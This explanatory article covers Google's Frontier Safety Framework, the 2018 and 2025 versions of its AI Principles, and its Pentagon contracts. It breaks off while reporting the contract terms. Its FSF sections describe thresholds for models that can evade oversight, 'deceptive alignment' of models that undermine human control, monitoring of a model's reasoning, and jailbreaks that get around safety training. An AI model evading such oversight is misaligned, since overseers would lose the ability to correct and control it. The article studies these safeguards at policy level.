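# Google's Frontier Safety Framework and the company's other AI rules

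## Google's AI rules and what each one governs

Google builds the Gemini AI models and uses them in its search engine, phones, office software and the cloud services it sells to other companies. It governs this work through several documents written at different times. The AI Principles are a general statement of how the company will develop and use AI. The Frontier Safety Framework (FSF) sets out how Google finds and reduces the most severe risks of its strongest models, such as help with a biological weapon or a major cyberattack. The Secure AI Framework (SAIF) is for protecting AI systems against attack, theft and tampering. Other rules apply to people who use Google's products, and the company uses its US securities filings to warn investors about risks.

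The names are easy to mix up, partly because Google uses the word "framework" in several of them. *Our approach to making AI helpful for everyone*, Google's index of its AI policy papers, also lists a TRUST Framework for AI agents and a Capacity Commitment Framework, which covers who pays for the electricity that data centers use.

### Alphabet, Google, Google DeepMind and Google Cloud

Alphabet Inc. is the parent company of Google, which is by far its largest subsidiary. Investors buy shares in Alphabet, elect its board and read its financial reports. Alphabet also owns smaller companies, including Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, and Isomorphic Labs, which uses AI to design drugs.

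Google DeepMind is Google's AI laboratory and trains the Gemini models. Google formed it in April 2023 by merging DeepMind, a London company it had bought in 2014, with its own research group, Google Brain. Google Cloud sells computing power, software and access to AI models to businesses and governments. It is also part of Google, although Alphabet reports its revenue separately.

Google DeepMind trains each Gemini model, product teams elsewhere in Google build it into an app or a browser, Cloud sells access to it, and Alphabet tells investors about the money and the risks. Google also handles release decisions for models and applications separately. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), the company's annual account of its work on responsible AI, a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind approves model releases. Applications built on those models go through central expert risk reviews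 and several forums for particular kinds of product.

The AGI Futures Council brings together senior Google managers and board members of Alphabet, Google's parent company, to discuss artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Google takes to mean AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. The council offers the board and management "perspectives and recommendations". Google's description of the council's role does not include approving models.

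### The place of the Frontier Safety Framework

Google DeepMind published the first version of the FSF on May 17, 2024. Version 2.0 followed on February 4, 2025, version 3.0 on September 22, 2025, and the current version, 3.1, on April 17, 2026. Google DeepMind's *Our approach to safety* links to all four.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (FSF, 2026) opens by describing a set of protocols for severe risks that "complements Google’s suite of AI responsibility and safety practices". Google says the FSF also enables innovation and deployment "consistent with our AI Principles". On this account, the FSF neither replaces nor outranks the company's other rules. Those other practices cover a much wider range of harms, and a model could stay below every FSF threshold and still produce sexual content involving children or dangerous medical advice. Google also notes that other considerations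 may lead it to protect a model more strictly than the FSF requires.

Google has linked the FSF to its AI Principles from the start. In *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) placed the principles "at the heart of our work" and presented the FSF as a way to keep Google's practices in line with them. The FSF therefore gives Google a procedure for pursuing the principles' aims in one class of risk.

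That procedure applies to frontier models, which Google defines as general models with high-impact capabilities whose reasoning and ability to act as agents come near or exceed those of other Google models. The definition includes no fixed threshold for computing power and no comparison with competitors' models.

### Thresholds and risk domains

Most of the FSF depends on the Critical Capability Level (CCL), a level of capability at which a model, without safeguards, may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. To set a CCL, Google traces the main foreseeable paths by which a model could cause severe harm, then identifies the smallest set of capabilities the model would need to do so.

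A Tracked Capability Level, or TCL, is a point at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of significant but not severe harm. Google introduced TCLs in version 3.1. Google doesn't specify how many deaths or how much damage would separate "significant" from "severe", so outsiders cannot tell exactly where the line is.

Google sets an alert threshold slightly below a CCL as a warning. If a model crosses it, a CCL may be within reach before the next full assessment. Such a model may not yet be capable enough to cause significant harm if nobody restrains it, as a model at a TCL is, but its successor could be much more dangerous. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, had reached the alert threshold for cyber risk but not the CCL, according to a passage of Google's model card (a short public document on a model's tests and limits) reproduced by the website ConductAtlas. Google kept its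 safeguards in that domain in place.

The thresholds fall into four risk domains:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN).** A model reaches the CCL if it gives people with low to medium resources enough extra help to add expected harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. The TCL concerns the same people and attacks that would do significant harm.
- **Cyber.** The CCL is the point at which a model's help with high-impact cyberattacks adds expected harm on a severe scale. There is no TCL.
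- **Harmful manipulation.** Here the CCL describes a model that can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes settings, again with severe harm as the likely result. Google labels this CCL exploratory. This domain has no TCL either.
- **Machine learning research and development (ML R&D) and misalignment.** Misalignment means that a model pursues ends its developers did not intend. The domain has two CCLs, one for a model that has substantially accelerated AI progress and one for a model that could fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost. Its TCL covers stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches it when it understands its own circumstances, and can evade basic oversight, well enough that Google cannot rule out its "significantly undermining human control".

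The acceleration CCL describes a model that "has been used to accelerate AI development", so on a literal reading a model reaches it only after the acceleration has happened. The other CCLs describe what a model could do, which testers can look for before release. For acceleration, protection therefore depends mostly on the alert threshold.

### The five steps

Google begins with **risk identification**. Its staff draw on internal lists of risks, their own expertise and outside research to decide which dangers from its models could be significant or severe. So far they have identified the four domains above, and Google has written specific scenarios in which the harm in each domain could occur. It continues to look for other domains.

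The next step is **inherent risk assessment**, which measures what a model could do with no safeguards in place. Google carries out a full "critical capability assessment" before it first releases a new frontier model to anyone outside the company. The assessment centers on early warning evaluations, which are tests that target the scenarios from the first step. Testers try to give the model suitable software and enough computing time, because a determined attacker would do the same and a model without them would look weaker than it is. Google may skip the assessment for a small release, such as one to a few trusted testers, if the responsible internal body accepts the remaining risk.

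Google repeats the full assessment for a later version of the same model only if that version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, and if the company believes the gain could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. To check, staff compare versions on general benchmarks after each round of post-training, the later stage of training that shapes a model's behavior. They may also run lighter forms of the early warning tests.

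For ML R&D, Google may also rely on evidence of how fast its own research is progressing. It reasons that outsiders might try harder than Google to draw out a model's skill with weapons or hacking, but are unlikely to put more effort into AI research than Google does. The argument is reasonable, but it means that the best evidence on two of the five CCLs is internal to Google.

The newest assessments, in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026), follow this scheme. The report has both CCL and TCL assessments for CBRN risk and loss of control, but only CCL assessments for cyber and harmful manipulation. Google DeepMind found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, but it did find that some parts of the work are becoming automated while humans remain involved.

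The third step is **risk mitigation**. When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google assesses how close the model is to the CCL and draws up a response plan. Most plans center on two kinds of safeguard. Security mitigations stop people from stealing or altering the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has the weights may be able to remove every other protection. Google uses SAIF and its common security infrastructure for this. Deployment mitigations limit what people can do with a released model. They include training the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring its use, suspending accounts, checking users' identities and fixing "jailbreaks", which are ways of getting around its safety training.

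A response plan may also move the alert threshold if Google judges that the risks remain acceptable and the model is still far from the CCL. There is a good technical reason to allow this, because models often pass an easy test well before they can perform the dangerous task it is meant to indicate. But Google, which would bear the burden of stronger safeguards, also decides whether the warning was premature. The FSF also doesn't fix most safeguards in advance, so Google may choose them when a model reaches a level, based on the threats at the time.

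In the fourth step, **residual risk assessment**, Google estimates the danger that remains after the safeguards. Staff attack the safeguards, run automated tests and study how an adversary might behave. They may also consider how widely Google plans to release the model and how often people have tried to misuse similar ones. For a model at a CCL, they must add a safety case, which is a written argument that the severe risks have fallen to an acceptable level and must be open to assessment. A model at a TCL gets this step's assessment but no safety case.

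The last step is the **risk acceptance determination**. If a model has reached no CCL or TCL, Google treats its risk as acceptable for the FSF's purposes and the process ends. If it has reached one, Google must be satisfied that the deployment mitigations have reduced the risk enough and that security around the weights is adequate. For the misuse domains (CBRN, cyber and harmful manipulation), the mitigation requirement covers only releases outside Google. For ML R&D and misalignment, it also covers high-risk uses inside the company, such as letting a model build security infrastructure or automate AI research. The requirement does not stop Google from developing the model further in either case.

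There is no numerical test for "acceptable", and Google DeepMind concedes that its judgments will often be partly subjective. For misuse risks, Google may consider what competitors have already released. If another company offers an equally capable model with few protections, Google may conclude that its own release adds little danger. That is reasonable for a single decision, since an attacker who can already use the other model gains little from Google's. But if every developer reasoned this way, the least careful one would set the standard for all of them. Google acknowledges a version of this problem when it writes that some safeguards protect society only if the whole industry adopts them.

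### The layers side by side

The table lists the FSF with Google's other rules and disclosures. "Enforce" here means having the power to make someone comply or to impose a consequence if they don't.

| Document or process | First issued and current version | Issued by | What it governs | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Principles | June 2018; rewritten February 2025 | Google | The company's general conduct in AI | Google's management |
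| Frontier Safety Framework | May 2024; version 3.1, April 2026 | Google DeepMind, for Google | A frontier model and its severe risks | Google's internal governance bodies; public authorities where AI law applies |
| Secure AI Framework | June 2023; SAIF 2.0, October 2025 | Google | The security of an AI system | Google, for its own systems |
| Launch reviews | Internal process; no public version | Google DeepMind for models, Google for applications | The release of a model or product | The review forums |
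| Content safety policies | Web pages; no version numbers | Google | What a product may produce | Google's product and safety teams |
| Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy | March 2023; revised December 2024 | Google | What a user may do | Google, by restricting or closing accounts |
| Model cards and safety reports | Separate documents for individual models | Google DeepMind | Public information about a model | Google; public authorities where law requires disclosure |
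| Responsible AI Progress Report | Yearly since 2019; latest February 2026 | Google | Public information about the company's practices | Nobody outside Google; publication is voluntary |
| Annual and quarterly financial reports | Alphabet's first annual report, 2016; latest annual report, February 2026 | Alphabet | Investors' information | The US Securities and Exchange Commission; shareholders in court |

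A user who asks the Gemini app for help making a nerve agent breaks the Prohibited Use Policy, and Google can close the account. If the app answers, it also violates Google's content safety policies. The model has reached the FSF's CBRN thresholds only if its help would actually bring a person of modest means closer to an attack, which a muddled or useless answer would not do. If someone stole the model's weights, the relevant rules would be the security measures that Google takes from SAIF, because closing accounts would have no effect.

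As the last column of the table shows, Google itself enforces most of these layers. Alphabet's financial reports are the clear exception, because a misleading statement in them can lead to regulatory action or a lawsuit.

Google wrote the first version of the FSF as a voluntary commitment, but a California law known as SB 53 now requires large AI developers to publish and follow such a framework, and lets the state's attorney general seek penalties if they do not. The EU's AI Act imposes its own duties on companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models. Anthropic and OpenAI have each written a separate document to meet these obligations. Google does not appear to have done so, as a member of the research organization GovAI observes in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the new version. The FSF therefore seems to be both Google's own safety policy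 and the document a regulator would use to judge its conduct.

A regulator would find Google's procedure easier to check than its chain of command. The governance section of version 3.1 is one paragraph, in which Google says it has allocated responsibilities across the organization and has ways to escalate concerns. Elsewhere, Google gives "the appropriate governance function" the power to accept a risk but does not name that function. The GovAI writer welcomes the new version overall but calls the governance section thin, pointing out that it does not specify who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree.

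## What the AI Principles require, from 2018 to the 2025 revision

The AI Principles are the oldest of Google's AI rules. According to Google's *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025), they inform the others, including the FSF and SAIF. Whether the principles can stop Google from doing anything depends on the kind of rule they contain.

A prohibition commits the company not to do a certain thing, whatever the benefits. A balancing test allows a project if its benefits outweigh its harms by some margin, so someone has to weigh the two each time. A process duty requires the company to take some step, such as holding a review or monitoring a product after release, but does not dictate the outcome. Google's principles also include statements of aims, such as advancing science, which rule nothing out.

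The 2018 version of the AI Principles had three kinds of rules: prohibitions, balancing tests and process duties. The version that replaced it on February 4, 2025 has a balancing test and several process duties, but no prohibitions.

### Project Maven

Project Maven was the Pentagon's first major effort to work with technology companies on AI. In September 2017, Google won a Maven contract through ECS Federal, a Virginia contractor, to help analysts interpret images from the military's 1,100 drones. The Intercept (2018) described the purpose as better targeting of air strikes against the Islamic State. Google executives played down the contract as a $9 million deal, but the company expected the work to grow to $250 million a year.

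The Intercept and the technology site Gizmodo revealed the contract in March 2018. More than 4,000 employees signed a letter asking Google to cancel it, and at least a dozen resigned, according to Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). On June 1, Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would let the contract lapse in March 2019. Google did not promise to turn down other military AI work.

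The employees wanted more than that. In their letter, quoted by The Washington Times (2018), they asked for an enforced policy that "neither Google nor its contractors will ever build warfare technology". A few days after Greene's announcement, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published the AI Principles, which were narrower than the policy the employees had requested. Google would not develop AI for use in weapons, but would keep working with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

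### The 2018 text

Pichai set out seven objectives and called them "concrete standards" that would govern research and products and affect business decisions. AI should be socially beneficial, avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias, be built and tested for safety, be accountable to people, incorporate privacy, meet high scientific standards, and be available for uses that fit the other principles.

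Some of these principles included specific instructions. Under the first, Google would proceed where it believed the likely benefits would "substantially exceed" the foreseeable risks. The third committed it to monitoring AI after deployment "in appropriate cases", and the fourth to giving people suitable opportunities for feedback, explanation and appeal. The seventh listed four factors for judging technology that people could use for good or ill: its main purpose and likely use, whether it was unique or widely available, the scale of its effect, and whether Google was supplying a general tool or a custom one.

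Google then named four kinds of application that it would not design or deploy:

1. "Technologies that cause or are likely to cause overall harm."
2. Weapons, and anything else built or used mainly to "cause or directly facilitate injury to people".
3. Technologies that collect or use information for surveillance in breach of "internationally accepted norms".
4. Technologies with a purpose that goes against "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights".

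The ban on overall harm worked as another balancing test. Where there was a material risk of harm, Google would proceed only if it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks, and it would build in safety constraints. The other three bans were prohibitions that applied "in addition to" the seven objectives, so Google would have to refuse to build a missile guidance system even if its benefits outweighed its risks.

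All three prohibitions were narrower than people often remember. In 2018 Google ruled out only surveillance that violates international norms, which it did not list, though Human Rights Watch (2025) described the principles as ruling out AI whose primary purpose is surveillance. The principles had no section banning military use, and Pichai expressly welcomed several kinds of military work in his post, but Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025) refers to a section that "prohibited military use".

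It is unclear whether the weapons clause would have kept Google out of Project Maven. Software that labels objects in drone video for people choosing bombing targets arguably facilitates injury directly. Google could have answered that the software's principal purpose was to sort images and that officers decided whom to strike several steps later. Someone has to decide whether a prohibition covers a particular case, even though it leaves no room for weighing once it does.

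Google also kept the right to change the list. A 2024 copy of its official principles page includes a sentence below the four items that does not appear in Pichai's post: "As our experience in this space deepens, this list may evolve." There was no outside enforcement, and CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance* pointed out that Pichai did not specify how Google or Alphabet would be held accountable for following the principles. The list did have some effect. In *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), Alex Turner, a research scientist who resigned from Google DeepMind that year over the company's military work, credits the list with leading Google to drop its bid for a $10 billion contract in 2018.

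### The 2025 text

The current version of Google's *AI Principles* has three headings: "Bold innovation", "Responsible development and deployment" and "Collaborative progress, together". ConductAtlas, which saves copies of company policies, last captured the page on October 21, 2026 and has recorded no changes to it since tracking began.

The balancing test comes first, under "Bold innovation". Google will develop and deploy AI where the "likely overall benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks". The company's 2025 progress report calls this idea "core" to the principles. Because of the word "substantially", a project whose benefits only slightly exceed its risks would fail. But Google doesn't explain how to compare a benefit to one group with a harm to another, or who does the comparing. In 2018, it promised to proceed "only where" the benefits were large enough. It has since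 dropped "only", so the sentence describes what Google will do without stating what it will refuse to do. Most readers will still read the sentence as if it included "only", as ConductAtlas does in its paraphrase.

The process duties are under the second heading, where Google promises "appropriate human oversight", along with due diligence and ways for people to give feedback. Their purpose is to keep its AI in line with what users want, with the company's responsibilities to society, and with accepted principles of international law and human rights. In 2018, Google ruled out any technology whose purpose violated those principles of law and human rights. They are now one of several considerations for its oversight, and the sentence does not set which takes priority when a customer's goals conflict with someone else's rights.

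Google arguably promises more on safety research than it did in 2018, when it said it would seek to develop its systems in line with the field's best practices. It now commits to investing in safety and security research and benchmarks, finding technical solutions to risks, and sharing what it learns. It also promises rigorous design, testing, monitoring and safeguards against harmful outcomes, though Google decides how much of all this is enough.

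Under the third heading, Google mostly sets out aims. It wants to make tools that other people can build on, and to work with researchers, governments and civil society.

### The two versions compared

The table gives the substance of each clause, with the kind of rule in brackets.

| Subject | 2018 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits and risks | Proceed where benefits substantially exceed foreseeable risks (balancing test) | Develop and deploy where benefits substantially outweigh foreseeable risks (balancing test) | Kept |
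| Overall harm | Where there is a material risk, proceed only if benefits substantially outweigh it, with safety constraints (balancing test) | No separate clause | Dropped; the general test covers the same ground |
| Weapons | Do not design or deploy (prohibition) | Nothing | Dropped |
| Surveillance that violates international norms | Do not design or deploy (prohibition) | Nothing | Dropped |
| International law and human rights | No technology whose purpose contravenes them (prohibition) | Oversight and due diligence to align with them (process duty) | Reworded, and a different kind of rule |
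| Uses that could be harmful | Limit them; judge likely uses by four factors (process duty) | Nothing specific | Dropped |
| Human control | Appropriate human direction and control (process duty) | Appropriate human oversight (process duty) | Reworded |
| Redress | Opportunities for feedback, explanation and appeal (process duty) | Feedback mechanisms (process duty) | Feedback kept; explanation and appeal dropped |
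| Testing | Strong safety practices; testing and monitoring in appropriate cases (process duty) | Rigorous design, testing, monitoring and safeguards (process duty) | Reworded |
| Safety research | Seek to follow its best practices (process duty) | Invest in it and share the results (process duty) | Reworded and widened |
| Unfair bias | Seek to avoid unjust effects, especially on groups named in the text (aim) | Use testing and safeguards to avoid it (process duty) | Reworded; the named groups dropped |
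| Privacy | Notice, consent, transparency and control over data (process duty) | Promote privacy and security (aim) | Reworded, with less detail |
| Local norms | Respect cultural, social and legal norms where Google operates (aim) | Nothing | Dropped |
| Science | Rigor, open inquiry and shared knowledge (aim) | Scientific method, rapid iteration and open inquiry (aim) | Reworded |
| Intellectual property | Nothing | Respect it (aim) | Added |
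| Economic progress and innovation by others | Economic factors to consider; AI knowledge to share (aim) | Drive progress; provide tools that help others innovate (aim) | Expanded |

The provisions Google removed outright were mostly limits on particular uses. It kept the general duties to test, monitor and oversee, usually in fewer words. Some of the smaller removals could matter to ordinary people. For example, someone treated unfairly by an AI system could once point to Google's promise of an explanation and a chance to appeal.

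### A surveillance product under each version

Suppose a police force asks Google to build a system that matches faces in street-camera video of demonstrations to identity photos and records who attended. The police want it because some demonstrations end in assaults they cannot solve.

In 2018, a reviewer at Google would have had to ask first whether this system was surveillance, which it plainly is, and then whether it violated internationally accepted norms. Google did not define those norms, but the reviewer could have consulted the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that protects privacy and peaceful assembly. A permanent file on everyone who attends a lawful protest would very probably violate them. Google would then have had to refuse, however many assaults the system might solve.

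If the police had instead asked to search the same cameras for one missing child, under a court order, the surveillance would probably not have violated any norm. The reviewer would then have moved on to the balancing test and the four factors, which include whether Google was building a custom product.

Under the 2025 version, the reviewer starts by weighing the benefits against the risks, even for the system aimed at protesters. It might help the police solve assaults, but it could also lead to false matches and wrongful arrests, and people might stay at home because they fear ending up in a file. The reviewer also has to carry out due diligence on human rights, and the review could easily end in a refusal. But the police could offer to delete the records after 30 days, have an officer check every match and use the system only for serious crimes. These safeguards would lower the risks and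 provide human oversight, and Google could then approve the project without breaking its principles. Under the 2018 version, these safeguards would have helped only if they brought the surveillance within international norms.

The two versions could therefore lead to the same decision, but they differ in which arguments count and in what an outsider could show afterwards. If Google had built the system in 2020, a critic could have compared it with the clause and alleged a breach. Under the 2025 version, the critic would have to show that Google had misjudged the balance of benefits and risks, without seeing how Google had assessed them.

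Neither version deals well with a police force that buys ordinary image-recognition software from Google Cloud and uses it to build its own surveillance system. The surveillance clause covered technologies that gather or use information for surveillance, and a general image-recognition tool is hard to describe that way. Under the four factors, a reviewer at least had to consider how easily a customer could adapt a product to a harmful use.

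### Google's reasons for the change

James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, and Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, announced the new version in a Google post titled *Responsible AI*. They argued that since 2018 AI had grown from a niche research subject into a general-purpose technology that billions of people use. They wrote that groups including the G7 and the International Organization for Standardization had since published common standards, and that Google had learned more about the risks from experience. They also argued that democracies should lead the worldwide competition in AI, and that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together on AI that, among other things, "supports national security".

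Manyika and Hassabis did not mention weapons or surveillance in the post, or say that the list of excluded applications was gone. They made two commitments that appear only in the announcement. They wrote that Google's work would "stay consistent with" international law and human rights, which is firmer than the wording of the principles. They also kept part of one of the old factors, promising to consider whether a project needs custom development or relies on widely available technology.

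Hassabis gave a fuller defense in interviews. He told Axios that many companies now offered capable models and that "Western democratic values are under threat", so Google had a duty to help where it was especially well placed to do so. He said he still opposed lethal autonomous weapons. In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, Perrigo (2025) asked whether he had compromised on Google's promise, when it bought DeepMind, not to use the lab's technology for military purposes. Hassabis said no. "Nothing’s changed about our principles," he said, because the test had always been whether benefits substantially outweighed the risk of harm.

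Hassabis is right about the balancing test, which appeared twice in the 2018 text. But that text also had prohibitions, meant to rule out some projects without weighing their benefits against their risks, and he and Manyika had just announced a version without them. Turner makes the same objection and says that deciding case by case is not a principle: "A principle is something you commit to in advance".

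The point about widely available models is stronger. The same reasoning lets Google consider competitors' releases when it accepts a misuse risk under the FSF, but it only works as part of a balancing test. In 2018, availability was one of Google's four factors, but Google chose not to apply it to weapons. For custom work, Hassabis named cyber defense and biosecurity as areas where Google should help. The 2018 version allowed both, and Pichai had listed cybersecurity, so Google could have helped with either without dropping the prohibitions. A wish to work more closely with governments on national security explains the change better, because some of that work could involve weapons or surveillance.

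The best argument for Google is the more general one that fixed rules become outdated. Hassabis made this argument about a safety charter for DeepMind, in a book passage that Turner quotes. He said that if you write such rules years ahead, "you’ll probably draw the lines in the wrong places". For example, the 2018 weapons clause would have stopped Google from helping a democracy under invasion to aim its artillery, and many people would think that line was wrong. But a company usually wants to revisit its rules when a large customer or a government is pressing it to, which is when its judgment of benefits and harms is least reliable.

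Google can still refuse work after a review, even without a list of prohibited uses. In February 2026 it withdrew, after an internal ethics review, from a $100 million Pentagon contest for technology to control drone swarms by voice, according to a Bloomberg report that Turner quotes. Google officially cited a lack of "resourcing".

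## Whether the 2025 revision of the AI Principles weakened frontier safety commitments

Google announced its new AI Principles on February 4, 2025, in a post that also introduced version 2.0 of the FSF and the company's sixth annual progress report on responsible AI. In that post, Google presented the principles and the FSF together as preparation for "the next phase of AI transformation". Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025) covered the FSF update that morning, a week before an international AI summit in Paris, but did not mention the principles.

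So on a single day Google dropped its bans on weapons and some kinds of surveillance, and expanded its rules for severe risks. The case that the revision nevertheless weakened Google's frontier commitments goes like this:

1. The FSF is subordinate to the AI Principles.
2. The revision removed the only absolute limits in the principles.
3. The FSF deals with misuse by threat actors and with loss of control over AI. It does not deal with uses that Google chooses to support for lawful customers.
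4. Some uses that could do severe harm, such as weapons for a national army, have therefore lost the only rule that barred them.

### Whether the FSF is subordinate to the principles

The first version of the FSF, published in May 2024 while the list of banned applications was still in force, said the protocols should enable AI deployment "consistent with our AI Principles". The same phrase appears in version 2.0, released the day Google removed the list, and in version 3.1. In *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), Google DeepMind promised to keep developing the FSF "guided by our AI Principles". The lab's current web page, *The Frontier Safety Framework*, says Google uses the FSF "alongside" the principles, which seems to treat the two as partners rather than rank one above the other.

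The review procedure is better evidence than any of these phrases. In version 3.1, Google DeepMind lists what reviewers may consider when they decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and the AI Principles are not on the list. Reviewers working under version 2.0 did not have to consult the principles before approving a safety case either. The FSF is subordinate to the principles in purpose, but Google could delete their weapons clause without changing any of the FSF's tests.

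The principles could still have an indirect influence, because "acceptable" has no numerical definition. Google DeepMind writes that safeguards should be proportionate, "balancing safety with innovation", and the revised principles begin with a heading about bold innovation. A reviewer who takes that emphasis seriously might tolerate a little more risk, although nothing in the text of the FSF indicates this.

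### What the principles lost, and whom the FSF covers

The comparison of the two versions showed that the revision removed the principles' only absolute limits. In the February 2025 post, Google pointed to its product policies and terms of use, which ban illegal uses of its services, among other things. But those rules bind customers, and a ban on illegal use does not restrict a government whose use is legal.

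The claim about lawful customers depends on what "threat actors" means. In both version 2.0 and version 3.1, Google DeepMind defines misuse risk as the risk of "threat actors using critical capabilities of deployed or exfiltrated models to cause harm", but neither version defines "threat actor". In computer security the term usually means an attacker, and the FSF's safeguards against misuse fit that meaning. Refusals, account suspensions and identity checks are for users Google wants to stop, which would not include an army that has signed a contract with Google.

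The capability levels are less clear about which actors they cover. The CBRN level concerns people with low to medium resources, which excludes the US military. The cyberattack and harmful manipulation levels do not specify an actor, so a model that adds severe expected harm through high-impact cyberattacks could reach the cyber level whether the likely attacker is a criminal gang or a military command. Google would then have to protect the model's weights and guard against misuse, but it would not have to treat a state's own cyber operation as misuse or refuse to help with it.

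Loss of control is different because a model that could evade oversight would be dangerous on a military network whatever the customer's intentions. Once a model reaches the tracked level for stealth and situational awareness, Google must judge the remaining risk before releasing it to anyone outside the company, including armed forces. The FSF therefore covers a military model that acts against its operators' wishes, but it has no rule about one that follows their orders.

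Version 3.1 of the Frontier Safety Framework covers military customers better than version 2.0 did. Version 2.0, from 2025, required an approved safety case only before "general availability", which Google defined as public release without significant restrictions on users. Release on a closed military network would not have met that definition. Once a model has reached a threshold, version 3.1, from 2026, requires a review before any release outside Google.

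### What the argument establishes

The 2025 revision removed Google's only advance ban on legal weapons and on surveillance that is legal in the United States but violates international norms. The FSF had never excluded either, and the revision did not change its contents.

The FSF became more detailed that day. Version 1.0 covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) widened biosecurity to cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks. It also recommended a security level for protecting the weights of models at each misuse CCL, using a scale from the research organization RAND. It recommended level 2 for models that could help with CBRN attacks or cyberattacks, level 3 for models that could substantially speed up AI progress, for example by doubling its rate, and level 4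 for models that could automate AI research entirely. Google also added a section on "deceptive alignment", its term for AI systems that deliberately undermine human control, and proposed automated monitoring of a model's written reasoning as an early safeguard. It dropped autonomy as a separate domain because the new section covered most of that risk.

The revised principles still refer to international law and human rights, which restrict weapons and surveillance. A reviewer could rely on those standards to reject a contract for indiscriminate weapons, but the principles no longer require a refusal.

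The FSF later lost some provisions, for reasons with no visible connection to the principles. In version 2.0, Google DeepMind named three internal councils that might approve the plan for a model at an alert threshold, and assigned one of them, the AGI Safety Council, to review how staff applied the FSF. Version 3.1 names none of them. Version 2.0 also raised the possibility of putting "deployment or further development on hold" until safeguards were ready, but version 3.1 has no equivalent sentence about halting development. On the other hand, Google removed a warning that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. These changes are better evidence of whether the frontier commitments are getting weaker than the AI Principles are.

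Another argument is that Google withdrew its promise not to build weapons when it became inconvenient, so there is no reason to expect the FSF to last longer. This argument about credibility does not depend on the FSF being subordinate to anything. Turner makes a similar point in *Why I left Google DeepMind* about senior staff who signed a 2018 pledge against lethal autonomous weapons and kept quiet about Google's military contracts: "The next commitment they make is worth less." This argument is harder to answer, since Google DeepMind expects the FSF to "evolve substantially". The best reply is that California law now requires Google to follow the framework it publishes, a protection the 2018 list never had, though Google can still publish a weaker framework.

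### Reactions to the revision

Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International condemned the removal of the weapons and surveillance pledges, according to IBTimes UK's *Incredibly Ashamed* (2026). In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner recounts that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI, criticized the company in 2025 for "reversing its stance on military AI applications". Turner also complains that employees had forced the 2018 principles on Google and that its leaders later "quietly defanged" them.

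The revision also had defenders outside the company. *Google Joins AI Peers In Military Work* points out that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all lifted restrictions on military uses in 2024, and that defense contractors such as Anduril and Palantir had taken up the work Google had given up. On this view, democracies have a right to defend themselves, and a company's refusal to take part doesn't remove the risks of military AI. That is a good reason to work with armed forces, but the 2018 principles already allowed a good deal of it.

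Google managers relied on the balancing test internally. At a staff meeting in January 2026, Tom Lue, a Google DeepMind vice president, told employees that the company had a "robust process" for checking defense partnerships against the principles. "The north star for the analysis is whether the benefits substantially exceed the risks," he said, according to Claw Times, which cited a report based on a recording. Hassabis said he was "very comfortable" with the approach. Three months later, Google signed a contract that was a difficult case for this process.

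### Gemini at the Pentagon

Google was already a large supplier to the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the War Department. It had won a share of a $9 billion military cloud contract, The Next Web reported. In December 2025 the department opened GenAI.mil, a platform that gave staff a Gemini-based chatbot, and in March 2026 Google made Gemini agents available to a workforce of three million for unclassified work, according to IBTimes UK.

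By then the department wanted every AI supplier to accept "any lawful use" of its models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to give up contract terms that barred mass domestic surveillance and lethal autonomous weapons. The department labeled the company a "supply chain risk", which threatened its business with military contractors, and Anthropic went to court.

Turner saw that Google would face the same demand. He recounts in *Why I left Google DeepMind* that he gathered about 250 signatures on a petition to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, and wrote a 25-page proposal with contract language and an internal review body. The proposal would have ruled out targeting without human control and untargeted profiling, while allowing uses such as missile defense. Hassabis sent him to two senior policy staff, but Google signed a deal before they had evaluated the proposal. Turner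 writes that senior managers had assured him the company would never agree to such terms.

On April 27, more than 580 employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, sent Pichai a letter asking him to refuse all classified military work. Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) quotes their warning that AI systems "can centralize power and that they do make mistakes". The same day, Google amended its existing contract to extend Gemini to classified networks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*. eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* (2026) values the original contract at $200 million.

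### The terms

The Information, a technology news site, first reported the terms, and most other outlets relied on its account. According to Built In's *Google Is Deepening Its AI Ties With the Pentagon*, the department may use Gemini for "any lawful government purpose", and Google cannot veto a use and must adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks.

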